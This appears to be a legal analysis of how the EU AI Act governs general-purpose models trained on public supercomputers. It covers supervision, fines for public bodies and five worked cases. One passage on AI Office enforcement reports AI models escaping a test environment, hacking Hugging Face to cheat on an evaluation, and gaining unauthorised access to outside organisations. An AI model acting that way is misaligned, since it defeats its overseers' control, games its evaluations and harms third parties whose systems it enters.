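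Applying all four conditions to every doctoral project would be excessive. EuroHPC could base a simple cut-off on the existing access modes for industry. According to the LUMI website, companies can get up to 50,000 GPU hours through a "Fast Lane" and must apply for "Large Scale" access for more. At the speed and utilisation used in step one, 50,000 hours on an H100 provide about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the lower threshold for a general-purpose model. EuroHPC could reserve basic security terms for large grants and the full list for projects that expect to pass 10^25 FLOP. It would have to add up grants to the same team so that a project could not avoid the conditions by splitting its application.

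Granting computing time in stages could help with enforcement. Using a tenth of JUPITER, the universities would need to train for about 290 days without interruption. If they received time in six-month allocations, as in the science call, they would have to apply at least twice, and EuroHPC could ask for test results before granting the second allocation.

EuroHPC has much less influence after training ends. It can refuse future applications and enforce any remedies in the agreement, but it cannot impose the AI Act's fines. A duty to report incidents would therefore need to continue for a fixed period after the last computing hour. The terms would also bind only the universities that accepted them, so they would not cover someone who stole the weights.

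One objection is that legislators deliberately exempted research, so a funder should not reimpose the same duties by contract. This is persuasive for small projects, where the paperwork could be out of proportion to the risk, but weaker for very large ones. The Act's recitals encourage researchers to comply voluntarily, and applicants who dislike the terms can decline the free computing time. Proportionate security terms would also leave researchers free to choose their questions and publish their findings.

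A defence ministry would instead object that an evaluation report could reveal what its model can do. EuroHPC could forgo the results and accept a statement from security-cleared testers that they had done the agreed tests. This condition would not interfere with the ministry's powers over national security, since the ministry could still train its model on national or commercial machines. The risk is that it would do so, leaving EuroHPC with no influence over the model.

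### Private customers and the limits of contract

Conditions on the EU's share would apply to only a small part of a gigafactory's computing time. At the €2 an hour assumed earlier, the EU's phase 1 money would buy just under 6% of the time at a large site. The states would buy about the same amount and could set their own terms. Private customers could use almost 90% of the site without accepting either set of conditions.

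EuroHPC could impose conditions on those customers indirectly by requiring the operator to include them in every customer contract. The user-screening duty already works similarly, since it applies to the whole site "without exception". A similar clause could have required customers to notify the operator before any training run above 10^25 FLOP.

The published specifications contain no such clause. Adding one for the large sites would now be difficult, because bidding closed on 3 December and a major new obligation could change the contract consortia competed for. EuroHPC could add one more easily for the medium sites, where bids are due in February, although it would have to revise documents that bidders are already using.

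Operators also have a commercial reason to resist disclosure requirements. Open Future points out that bidders must demonstrate demand, for example with letters of intent or signed contracts from future customers. A company that could rent processors elsewhere without disclosing its training runs might not sign.

The AI Act fills this gap for most private customers once they place a general-purpose model on the EU market, but it may not for a company that trains a model on commission for a single defence ministry. If the company pays for private capacity, EuroHPC's conditions for public users will not apply either. The operator will have to check who the customer is, but the specifications do not require it to find out what the model can do.

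## Who would supervise a publicly funded frontier model

The European Commission, through its AI Office, supervises a public body or publicly funded project that provides a model as it would a company, unless an exclusion applies. Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power over providers of general-purpose models, and national authorities can only ask it to act. The Commission, not a German regulator, would therefore supervise a German university that released a systemic-risk model, even if a German ministry had paid for the training.

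This becomes awkward when the Commission has also paid for the computing time, and more so if the Commission releases a model itself.

### The Commission's powers over a provider

The Act lets the AI Office ask a model provider for information, evaluate the model and demand changes. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these three powers as designed to escalate in that order. The Commission can fine a provider that fails to cooperate at any stage.

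The usual first step is a request for information. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, plus anything else it needs to assess compliance. The extra information matters for open-source projects, because many of them have no duty to write the documentation. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines for a misleading answer. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the Commission sends the request.

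Article 91 also covers providers that are not legal entities, such as some research consortia. The people who represent the consortium by law or under its statutes must reply on its behalf. Lawyers may reply for a provider, but the provider remains responsible for what they send.

If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, a committee of member-state representatives. The Office can also evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate its risks, even if it doesn't suspect a breach. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

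Anyone can download an openly released model, so the AI Office could start testing it without the provider's help. It would still need the provider for unreleased versions, training code and internal test results. If these are on a shared supercomputer, the provider should make sure its contract with the computing centre allows the Commission access, because the Commission can fine the provider for refusing it.

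Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to meet its basic duties. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce that risk. It can also tell the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The article calls these measures "requests", but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one. A provider of a systemic-risk model can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

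A Commission order restricting a model would conflict with the terms of some publicly funded projects, which get free computing time from EuroHPC on condition that they make their models widely available. EuroHPC could hardly penalise a project for obeying the order, but a careful grant agreement would rule out such a penalty.

### What a fine means for a university or ministry

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a model provider for an intentional or negligent breach. The fine can be up to 3% of the provider's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its response before deciding.

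The two ceilings are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the maximum stays at €15 million however small the provider is. For a university with an annual income of €300 million, this is 5% of its income. For a start-up with a turnover of €10 million, it is one and a half times its turnover.

Article 99, which covers most other fines under the Act, caps fines on small companies at the lower of the percentage and the fixed sum, so the start-up could pay at most €300,000 for a comparable breach of the rules on systems. The Digital Omnibus extended this protection to somewhat larger companies but did not add it to Article 101. Small model providers therefore have to rely on the requirement that fines be proportionate.

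The Act does not explain what "turnover" means for a body that lives mostly on taxes. There are two possible readings:

- **Only commercial income counts.** A ministry that sells nothing has no turnover, so its maximum fine is €15 million.
- **The whole budget counts.** A ministry with a budget of €40 billion could face a fine of up to €1.2 billion.

The first reading is more natural, since turnover normally means income from sales. The Omnibus also supports it slightly, because its rules on daily penalties for AI systems refer to "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover", which suggests that the legislators distinguished income from turnover. The choice of reading has no practical effect for most universities, but it would matter for one with a budget of €1.2 billion, of which €200 million came from fees and contracts. Its maximum fine would be €15 million on the first reading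 and €36 million on the second.

Article 99(8) lets each member state decide how far fines apply to its public authorities and bodies. A national exemption for universities would probably not protect them from fines as model providers, because the Commission imposes those fines under Article 101, which contains no such option and does not rely on national penalty rules. One could argue that "administrative fines" in Article 99(8) includes the Commission's fines, but national law could then block a power that the Act gives exclusively to the Commission.

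The Omnibus provides further evidence. It gives the AI Office power to fine the operators of certain AI systems and applies paragraphs 3 to 7 of Article 99 to those fines, but not paragraph 8. The legislators apparently did not want national choices to limit the AI Office's fines for systems, and they had even less reason to want such limits for models.

A fine could be harder to collect than to impose. Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes Commission decisions that require a payment directly enforceable only against "persons other than States". A university with its own legal personality would probably have to pay, as a company would. A ministry is part of the state, so if it refused to pay, the Commission might have to take the member state to the Court of Justice.

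A fine is also a weak deterrent for a ministry, because taxpayers bear the cost rather than shareholders. An order to restrict the model may be a more serious threat to a public provider, because it would defeat the purpose of the project and the politicians who funded it would see that.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Omnibus rewrote Article 75, which covers AI systems, but did not change the Commission's powers over models. The new Article 75 affects public bodies that build products on their own models.

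National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems. They check systems after release and can request documents, carry out evaluations and impose fines (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Article 75 now makes the AI Office the only supervisor of a system if the same provider, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. The AI Office also supervises AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

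The new article has exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and systems that police forces, border authorities and some financial institutions provide. The results for public bodies are as follows:

| What the public body supplies or uses | Who supervises it? |
| --- | --- |
| A university's general-purpose model | AI Office |
| A university's chatbot, built on its own model | AI Office |
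| A city council's chatbot, built on another provider's model | National authority |
| A border agency's screening tool, built on its own model | National authority for the tool, AI Office for the model |
| An EU agency's AI system | European Data Protection Supervisor |

The AI Office's powers over systems are now stronger in some ways than its powers over models. In a case about a system, its officials can enter the operator's premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until the operator complies. Articles 91 to 93, which cover models, provide for none of this. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" in its rules for setting amounts, but it grants only the power to impose fines.

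The AI Office could inspect a university's offices when investigating its chatbot, but it has no express power to do so when investigating the underlying model. It could perhaps still use what it found in a chatbot inspection to enforce the rules for models, because EU law limits the use of such information to "the purpose of this Regulation", and the regulation includes those rules. The university could object if the AI Office had opened the chatbot case as a pretext for investigating the model.

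When an investigation involves access to a public authority's data or AI system, the national market surveillance authority must assist the AI Office. The member state therefore takes part in the investigation but cannot veto it.

### Models released by EU institutions

EU institutions have a separate supervisor for their AI systems, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). This independent authority, which also monitors how the institutions handle personal data, is their market surveillance authority under Article 74(9) of the Act. According to DATUREX's *Art. 100 AI Act*, it can fine an institution that engages in a banned practice up to €1.5 million, while the maximum for any other breach is €750,000.

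The role covers many AI systems. *Towards trustworthy AI in the EU public administration* (EDPS, 2026) reports that a voluntary EDPS survey in 2025 found more than a hundred in use or under development across the EU's institutions and agencies. In the same document, the EDPS stresses that its independence extends to systems the Commission uses. One is GPT@EC, a general-purpose generative AI service that the Commission manages. The EDPS's own staff also use it, according to an EDPS (2026) data protection notice.

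None of this clearly covers a general-purpose model. Suppose the Commission trained a 400-billion-parameter model on EuroHPC machines and published the weights under its own name. It would be the provider, and under Article 88 it would also be the only authority able to enforce the provider's duties. It would have to notify itself, evaluate its own model and decide whether to order itself to recall the model. A fine would be pointless because the money would come from the EU budget and presumably return to it.

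The best argument for giving the EDPS a role is the wording of Article 74(9), which applies where EU institutions "fall within the scope of this Regulation". An institution that releases a model falls within that scope. Article 100 uses the same phrase in giving the EDPS the power to fine EU institutions (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 100*).

But market surveillance under the Act concerns AI systems. Article 100 requires the EDPS to consider the purpose of "the AI system" when it sets a fine, and Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power over models. The EDPS describes its own mandate as covering AI systems that EU institutions put into service or use, and does not claim a role for models. A recital of the Omnibus makes the same distinction. So only the Commission could probably enforce the model duties against itself.

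The EDPS could still supervise a chatbot that the Commission built on the model, and as data protection authority it could investigate personal data in the training set. The European Ombudsman could look into complaints of maladministration. Neither could require the Commission to test the model for dangerous capabilities as Article 55 does.

A model from another EU body would be easier to supervise, because the Commission would at least be supervising a different institution. However, the possible fines would be inconsistent. An EU agency could be fined up to €750,000 for breaking the rules for AI systems but, in theory, up to €15 million for a breach involving a model, because Article 101 sets no lower ceiling for EU bodies.

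### The Commission as funder and supervisor

The Commission could have a conflict of interest even without releasing a model itself. It helps fund EuroHPC's supercomputers and represents the EU on EuroHPC's Governing Board, where the EU holds half the votes. It also chose the EUROPA consortium as winner of the Frontier AI Grand Challenge. If EUROPA's model is a systemic-risk model, the Commission will have to judge whether the consortium has managed the risks properly.

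One commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, the Executive Vice-President for Technological Sovereignty, both promotes European AI infrastructure and oversees the AI Office. The AI Office itself enforces the Act and supports AI development in Europe.

Favouritism is a greater danger in decisions that outsiders rarely see, since the Commission is unlikely to favour a model openly. It could accept a weak argument that a model above 10^25 FLOP poses no systemic risk, or decide not to designate a capable model below that threshold. It could also accept inadequate answers to its questions and never start an evaluation. Under the Act, the Commission "may" use its powers, so it would seldom have to explain why it had not used them.

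The conflict could also distort enforcement against other providers. If the Commission fined an American company but not EUROPA, the company could claim that the Commission was protecting its own project. Even if the claim were false, the Commission would find it hard to disprove without revealing confidential information about both models.

The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor raised a related concern in their comments on the Omnibus proposal. They welcomed a recital stating that the AI Office would not supervise EU institutions' AI systems, but wanted legislators to put this in a binding article to ensure legal certainty and independent supervision. The final law still has it only in a recital. Their comments concerned systems, but the argument for independence is at least as strong for a model that the Commission funds or releases.

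Reasonable arguments support the present arrangement. Funding a project does not make the Commission its owner, and the Commission already enforces competition law against companies that receive EU grants. Few people can evaluate a frontier model, so dividing them between two authorities could leave both with too few experts. The Commission also has a political interest in making its best-known project comply, because a serious incident would embarrass it as the funder. This last argument is weaker after the model's release, when the Commission may have a reason to play down any problems.

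The existing safeguards help mainly when the Commission acts, and they do less when it does nothing:

- **The scientific panel.** These experts must be independent of AI providers, and they can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. But the Commission selects them, and it "may" issue an information request on their behalf without having to.
- **The Court of Justice.** It can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A provider would challenge a decision that was too harsh, but few outsiders would have the legal standing to challenge the Commission for being too lenient.
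- **The European Parliament.** It can question commissioners, withhold approval of how the Commission spent its budget and, by a two-thirds majority, dismiss the whole Commission. It cannot order an evaluation of a particular model.

Member states can follow the process through the AI Board, but many of them also pay for EuroHPC machines and gigafactories. A government that has spent €200 million on computing time has no obvious reason to want the resulting models restricted.

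Companies that build on a model have a right to complain to the AI Office about its provider. They may be the most useful check on a publicly funded model, because they will notice missing documentation or unexplained behaviour and have no stake in the funder's reputation.

### Proposals for a separate regulator

In its June 2023 negotiating position, the European Parliament proposed an AI Office that would be an independent EU body with its own legal personality. The final Act placed the office inside the Commission instead, although Parliament's version would have had a mostly coordinating role and weaker enforcement powers.

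The question of who supervises will come up again in two reviews that Article 112 requires. By 2 August 2028 the Commission must evaluate the AI Office, including whether the Office needs more powers and resources. By 2 August 2031 it must assess how well enforcement works and, where appropriate, propose changes, which could include a new EU agency. Because the Commission writes both reports, it will be judging whether to propose giving up some of its own powers.

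A separate agency would largely remove the conflict over funding if it had its own budget and did not award computing time. But it would take years to set up, and the first gigafactories should be running by mid-2028. Moving supervision of only the EU institutions' own models to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) would be quicker, but the EDPS already lists adequate staffing as a challenge and would have to recruit people who can test frontier models.

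As a more modest step, the Commission could promise to have independent experts evaluate every systemic-risk model it has helped to fund, and to publish their main findings. This would not require changing the law, because Article 92 already allows the Commission to appoint such experts. The AI Office would still decide how to respond, but it would have to do so in public.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

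The European Commission says the AI Office held technical compliance dialogues with providers of the most advanced models in the year before the office's enforcement powers began. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, says the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) says they went to more than 30 companies on 1 September. The later date is probably when the Commission made them public, since *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that the Commission confirmed the requests at a press briefing that day.

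According to TIC's en la Web, the requests covered the safety and security of the most advanced models, as well as copyright and transparency. The copyright and transparency requests focused on providers that had stayed out of the earlier dialogues or had not published a summary of their training content. A public laboratory could easily be among these providers if it believed that the research exclusion covered its release.

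Mätzler notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's new rules for systems, the recipient of a simple request does not have to answer it. Article 91 makes no such distinction for models and states that the provider "shall supply" the information, so a university that received such a letter should not treat answering as optional. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on models, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing.

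Two incidents made enforcement more urgent. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October, Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. The office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026, citing Euronews).

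Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. The OpenAI models escaped during a test, and the Act excludes testing before release. If the Commission decides that the provider's duties covered that test, a university whose very large model escaped during testing on a shared supercomputer could face similar questions.

As of 5 December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined a model provider or ordered a recall. It published draft procedural rules on 12 October, but these cover only the AI systems that the AI Office supervises under Article 75. Article 101 calls for separate rules on fining model providers. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, under the draft, six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year limit for imposing a fine, up to ten years in total.

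It is unconfirmed whether any publicly funded developer received a request. Press coverage has focused on OpenAI and Anthropic, but a list of more than 30 providers must extend well beyond the largest American companies and could include European developers that trained on EuroHPC machines.

The AI Office's capacity is a more basic limit. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July, according to Stan, or roughly one for each provider that received a request. Other parts of the AI Office share the work, and outside experts can help. The Omnibus now requires the AI Office to have adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the funding depends on each year's EU budget. With so few evaluators, the AI Office will probably prioritise the most capable and widely used models. A publicly funded model well behind the frontier might get little attention even without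 favouritism.

### How the AI Office could learn of an excluded model

The AI Office can supervise only the models it knows about, and it learns of most large models when their providers notify it. A developer that relies on an exclusion will usually conclude that it doesn't have to notify the AI Office. If the developer is wrong, the AI Office may not find out for years.

The other routes work best for models that outsiders know about. The scientific panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the criteria for systemic risk, but its members would normally need a publication, a benchmark result or a rumour to start from. Companies that build on a model can complain about it, but this doesn't help if no company has received the model. A whistleblower could report a secret research model, but reporting a classified military one might be a crime.

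Records of computing time may be the best source of information about models trained on public machines. The universities that plan to share a 400-billion-parameter model would need about 17 million processor-hours, or 8% of what JUPITER can supply in a year. Nobody could win that much of the EU's share of JUPITER's time without EuroHPC noticing, and the Commission sits on EuroHPC's board. The Commission's double role would be an advantage here, although it is a weakness when the Commission has to judge a model.

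The AI Office would still have to get the information from EuroHPC, which is a separate legal body and whose applicants may have submitted their plans in confidence. EuroHPC could solve this by telling applicants that it will inform the AI Office of any project expected to exceed 10^25 FLOP. The records would not cover training on a member state's own share of a machine, and they would contain little about private customers at a gigafactory.

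Once the AI Office knows about the model, it may still not know whether it can request information about it. Article 91 allows requests to "the provider", and a developer whose model falls outside the Act is not one. But the Commission often cannot tell whether an exclusion applies until it has asked who uses the model and for what. A sensible court would probably let it ask enough to settle that point, since any developer could otherwise avoid scrutiny by claiming an exclusion. A university that refused to answer could be fined for the refusal itself if the exclusion turned out not to apply.

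A defence ministry could refuse with more confidence, because it could invoke national security and the treaty right to withhold sensitive information. If it trained the model on a national supercomputer, the AI Office might not learn of the model until after a leak or an accident.

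## Five cases worked from start to finish

The five models below are invented, but public machines could realistically produce all of them in the next few years. Each verdict assumes that the Act, its thresholds and the Commission's guidelines stay as they were in December 2026. The percentages are rough estimates of the chance that the Commission would reach the same result, because there is still little practice to check them against. Processor-hours are for H100-equivalents running at the speed and utilisation used in step one.

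### Case 1: a university consortium publishes its weights

Six universities use a EuroHPC supercomputer to train a dense model with 22 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens. They want to study how well one model can learn many European languages. They then upload the weights to a public repository under the Apache 2.0 licence.

Training takes 5.3 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 370,000 processor-hours, so the model is general-purpose but far below the threshold for systemic risk (step one). The consortium is not a legal entity, so the coordinating university is probably the provider (step two). The upload is the release (step three). If the universities also post unfinished versions, the release comes earlier, when they post the first version trained on more than about 760 billion tokens, the point at which training passes 10^23 FLOP.

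The consortium claims the research exclusion. Its scientific question supports the claim, but its licence lets any company put the model in a product, which is hard to reconcile with a "sole purpose" of research (step four). The universities' other possible argument, that a free upload is not a commercial activity, is weak because the release is planned and involves six institutions.

The Act probably applies (75%). The coordinator needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, but the open-source relief removes the two documentation duties. The AI Office supervises compliance.

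The answer depends on the licence. If the universities allowed only research use and controlled who could download the weights, they would have a much better claim to the exclusion. But if that claim failed, the coordinator would lose the open-source relief and have all four basic duties. A cautious coordinator might prefer to keep the open licence and plan for two duties.

### Case 2: a research model becomes a service

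The same universities then train the 400-billion-parameter dense model from step one to study how very large models reason. The training uses 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP and takes about 290 days on a tenth of JUPITER. Each university keeps a copy of the weights. A year later, one of them starts selling companies access to the model through an API.

| Date | Event | Duties under the Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
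| 1 March 2027 | EuroHPC awards enough hours for the whole run | None, if research is the sole purpose |
| 1 April 2027 | Pre-training starts | None |
| 31 July 2027 | Training passes 10^25 FLOP | None |
| 16 January 2028 | Training ends | None |
| 1 February 2028 | The six universities receive the weights | None, because the research exclusion covers the sharing |
| 1 December 2028 | One university decides to sell access | The two weeks for notifying the Commission probably start |
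| 15 December 2028 | The two weeks end | Last day to notify |
| 1 February 2029 | The first customer gets access | Basic and systemic-risk duties apply |

The university that sells access is the provider because it helped develop the model and releases it under its own name. The Commission usually prefers to treat a consortium's coordinator as the provider, but that approach does not fit here because the consortium as a whole has released nothing.

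The notification date is the least certain part. The research exclusion arguably lasts until someone uses the model for another purpose. If it does, the university could wait until 15 February 2029, two weeks after the launch. But in its general FAQ, the European Commission says providers must notify it "when developing" a systemic-risk model. Notifying in December is safer and takes little effort.

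The launch is harder to prepare for. The university has two months to evaluate the model, assess its risks and document a training run that ended almost a year earlier, and the coordinator may hold the records of that run. It must also protect the model against theft, although five other universities have copies on machines it does not control. Their research use remains outside the Act, so the selling university can secure those copies only by agreement with them.

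The university could try to avoid the systemic-risk duties by arguing that a model of this size is no longer among the most advanced in 2029. According to the European Commission, a provider whose arguments succeed is free of these duties once the Commission informs it, but must notify again if the facts change substantially. The university would still have all four basic duties, because its paid API rules out the open-source relief.

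Both sets of duties very likely apply from the launch (90%), and notification is probably due in December (65%). The AI Office supervises the model, which had no supervisor under the Act before the decision to sell.

The answer would change if the university had already planned the service when it applied for computing time. Research would then never have been the partners' sole purpose, and the last day to notify would arguably have been 15 March 2027. If nobody notified and the Commission later designated the model, the systemic-risk duties would, according to the Commission, count from the moment the model met the condition, which here would be the end of July 2027. Emails and business plans from early 2027 could therefore be important evidence.

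### Case 3: a start-up trains a commercial model on free gigafactory time

In late 2028 a start-up wins free computing time on the EU's share of a large gigafactory. It trains a dense model with 30 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens and plans to sell access to law firms.

Training the model takes 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, so it is a general-purpose model without systemic risk. The training uses about 1 million processor-hours, worth €2 million at the price assumed earlier. That is around 5% of the hours the EU's phase 1 money would buy at the site in a year. Under the access terms, a start-up pays nothing for hours used for its own innovation.

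The start-up is the provider, because it develops the model and sells it under its own name (step two). The pre-release exclusion covers its work until it has customers. That exclusion probably ends when the start-up gives five law firms trial access through its API, even if they pay nothing and the public launch is months away. The start-up has no serious claim to the research exclusion, because it built the model to sell.

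From the first trial, the start-up has all four basic duties and the AI Office supervises it (95%). The maximum fine, €15 million, is more than seven times the value of the free computing time.

The start-up would not have these duties if it had adapted someone else's published model. Suppose it spent the same million hours further training Apertus, the Swiss model trained with about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This training would equal 23% of the original compute, below the one-third threshold, so the Swiss institutions would remain the model's provider and the start-up would be responsible only for the product it built. For a small company, avoiding these duties may be a better reason to start from an open model than saving computing time.

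### Case 4: a defence model gets a civilian version

A defence ministry hires a contractor to train a model for planning supplies and repairs, using public computing time at the same gigafactory. The contractor trains the 50-billion-parameter model on 12 trillion tokens, including some of the ministry's maintenance records. The contract bars the contractor from using the model for anyone else. Later the ministry lifts that ban, and the contractor sells a version to airlines and shipping companies.

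The original training takes 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so this is a general-purpose model without systemic risk. The run lasts about six weeks on 2,500 processors.

| Date | Event | Duties under the Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 September 2028 | The ministry and the contractor sign the contract | None |
| 1 October 2028 | Training starts | None |
| 12 November 2028 | Training ends | None |
| 1 February 2029 | The contractor delivers the model to the ministry | Probably none |
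| 1 June 2029 | The ministry lifts the ban, and the contractor starts fine-tuning for civilian use | None, because of the pre-release exclusion |
| 1 September 2029 | An airline gets the civilian version | Basic duties begin for the contractor |
| 1 October 2029 | The contractor launches the product publicly | No change |

Until June 2029 the contractor can rely on the security exclusion if the work falls under national security, because the ministry entrusted it with the task (step five). If the work is only ordinary defence logistics, the contractor can still argue that neither it nor the ministry has placed the model on the market. The ministry's planning tool is exempt in either case, and stays exempt after the civilian sales begin.

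The contractor is the provider of the whole model, and its duties are not limited to the fine-tuning, because it trained the model from the start and now releases it under its own name. It might claim that it has only modified the ministry's model, since fine-tuning on 500 billion tokens takes 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about 4% of the original compute and well below one third. This argument should fail, because the one-third test is for organisations that adapt someone else's model.

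This creates a problem with the training summary, which must cover the ministry's records as well as the civilian data. The ministry could agree to a general description of its records. If it refused, the contractor could build the civilian version from a copy of the weights saved before training on those records began.

Lifting the ban should not make the ministry a provider, since the contractor already has the weights. The ministry would be more likely to count as one if it supplied the model to several companies itself. EuroHPC might object if a model built with free public computing hours became a commercial product, but that dispute would be about access terms and would not affect the contractor's duties under the Act.

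The contractor very likely has the basic duties from September 2029 (90%), with the AI Office as supervisor. The February delivery to the ministry probably created no duties (70%). The first thing to check is whether the original contract let the contractor reuse the model commercially. If it did, the February delivery could count as the first release, and the duties would have started seven months earlier.

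### Case 5: an EU institution trains a model for its staff

An EU institution other than the Commission trains an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 500,000 processor-hours on a EuroHPC machine. The institution builds the model into an assistant that helps its staff summarise and translate internal documents. Nobody outside the institution receives the weights or uses the assistant.

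The model is general-purpose, and the institution would be its provider if it released the model. None of the exclusions fits well once staff start using the assistant. Office work is not scientific research, the pre-release exclusion does not cover the assistant after it goes into service, and the national-security clause protects member states rather than EU bodies.

The institution's best argument is that it has not placed the model on the market. It uses its own model for internal work that is not essential to a service for others and does not affect people's rights (step three). The model duties therefore probably do not apply (75%). The assistant is still an AI system in service, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises it.

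The answer would change if the institution also used the assistant to rank job applicants, which affects people's rights. The institution would then probably have the basic duties, and the AI Office would supervise the model while the EDPS continued to supervise the assistant.

If the institution opened the assistant to staff at other EU bodies, it would appear to be providing a service to others, but this may not be a commercial activity if the bodies only share costs. The institution should ask the AI Office before expanding access.

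### The results and some common mistakes

| Case | Size class | Provider | Release event | Exclusion claimed | Supervisor of the model | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Published university model | General-purpose | Coordinating university | Upload of the weights | Research: probably fails | AI Office | Two basic duties (75%) |
| 2. Research model sold as a service | Systemic-risk | University that sells access | First customer, 1 February 2029 | Research: valid until the decision to sell | AI Office | All basic and systemic-risk duties (90%) |
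| 3. Start-up's commercial model | General-purpose | Start-up | First trial customer | Pre-release: ends with the first trial | AI Office | All four basic duties (95%) |
| 4. Defence model with a civilian version | General-purpose | Contractor | First civilian customer, 1 September 2029 | Security: does not cover the civilian version | AI Office | All four basic duties (90%) |
| 5. EU institution's staff model | General-purpose | Institution, if it releases the model | Probably none | None fits; relies on not having released the model | None, unless released | No model duties (75%) |

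Some mistakes are easy to make in cases like these:

- Treating a research grant as proof of the research exclusion. In case 2, the same grant supports the exclusion in 2028 and is no help in 2029.
- Treating open release as full relief. The coordinator in case 1 still has two duties, and an open release in case 2 would not have removed any.
- Treating one military customer as taking a whole model out of the Act. The ministry's own use in case 4 is exempt, but the contractor's sale to an airline is not.
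- Counting from the public launch. In case 4 the duties begin a month before the launch, and in case 2 the university probably has to notify the Commission before it has any customers.
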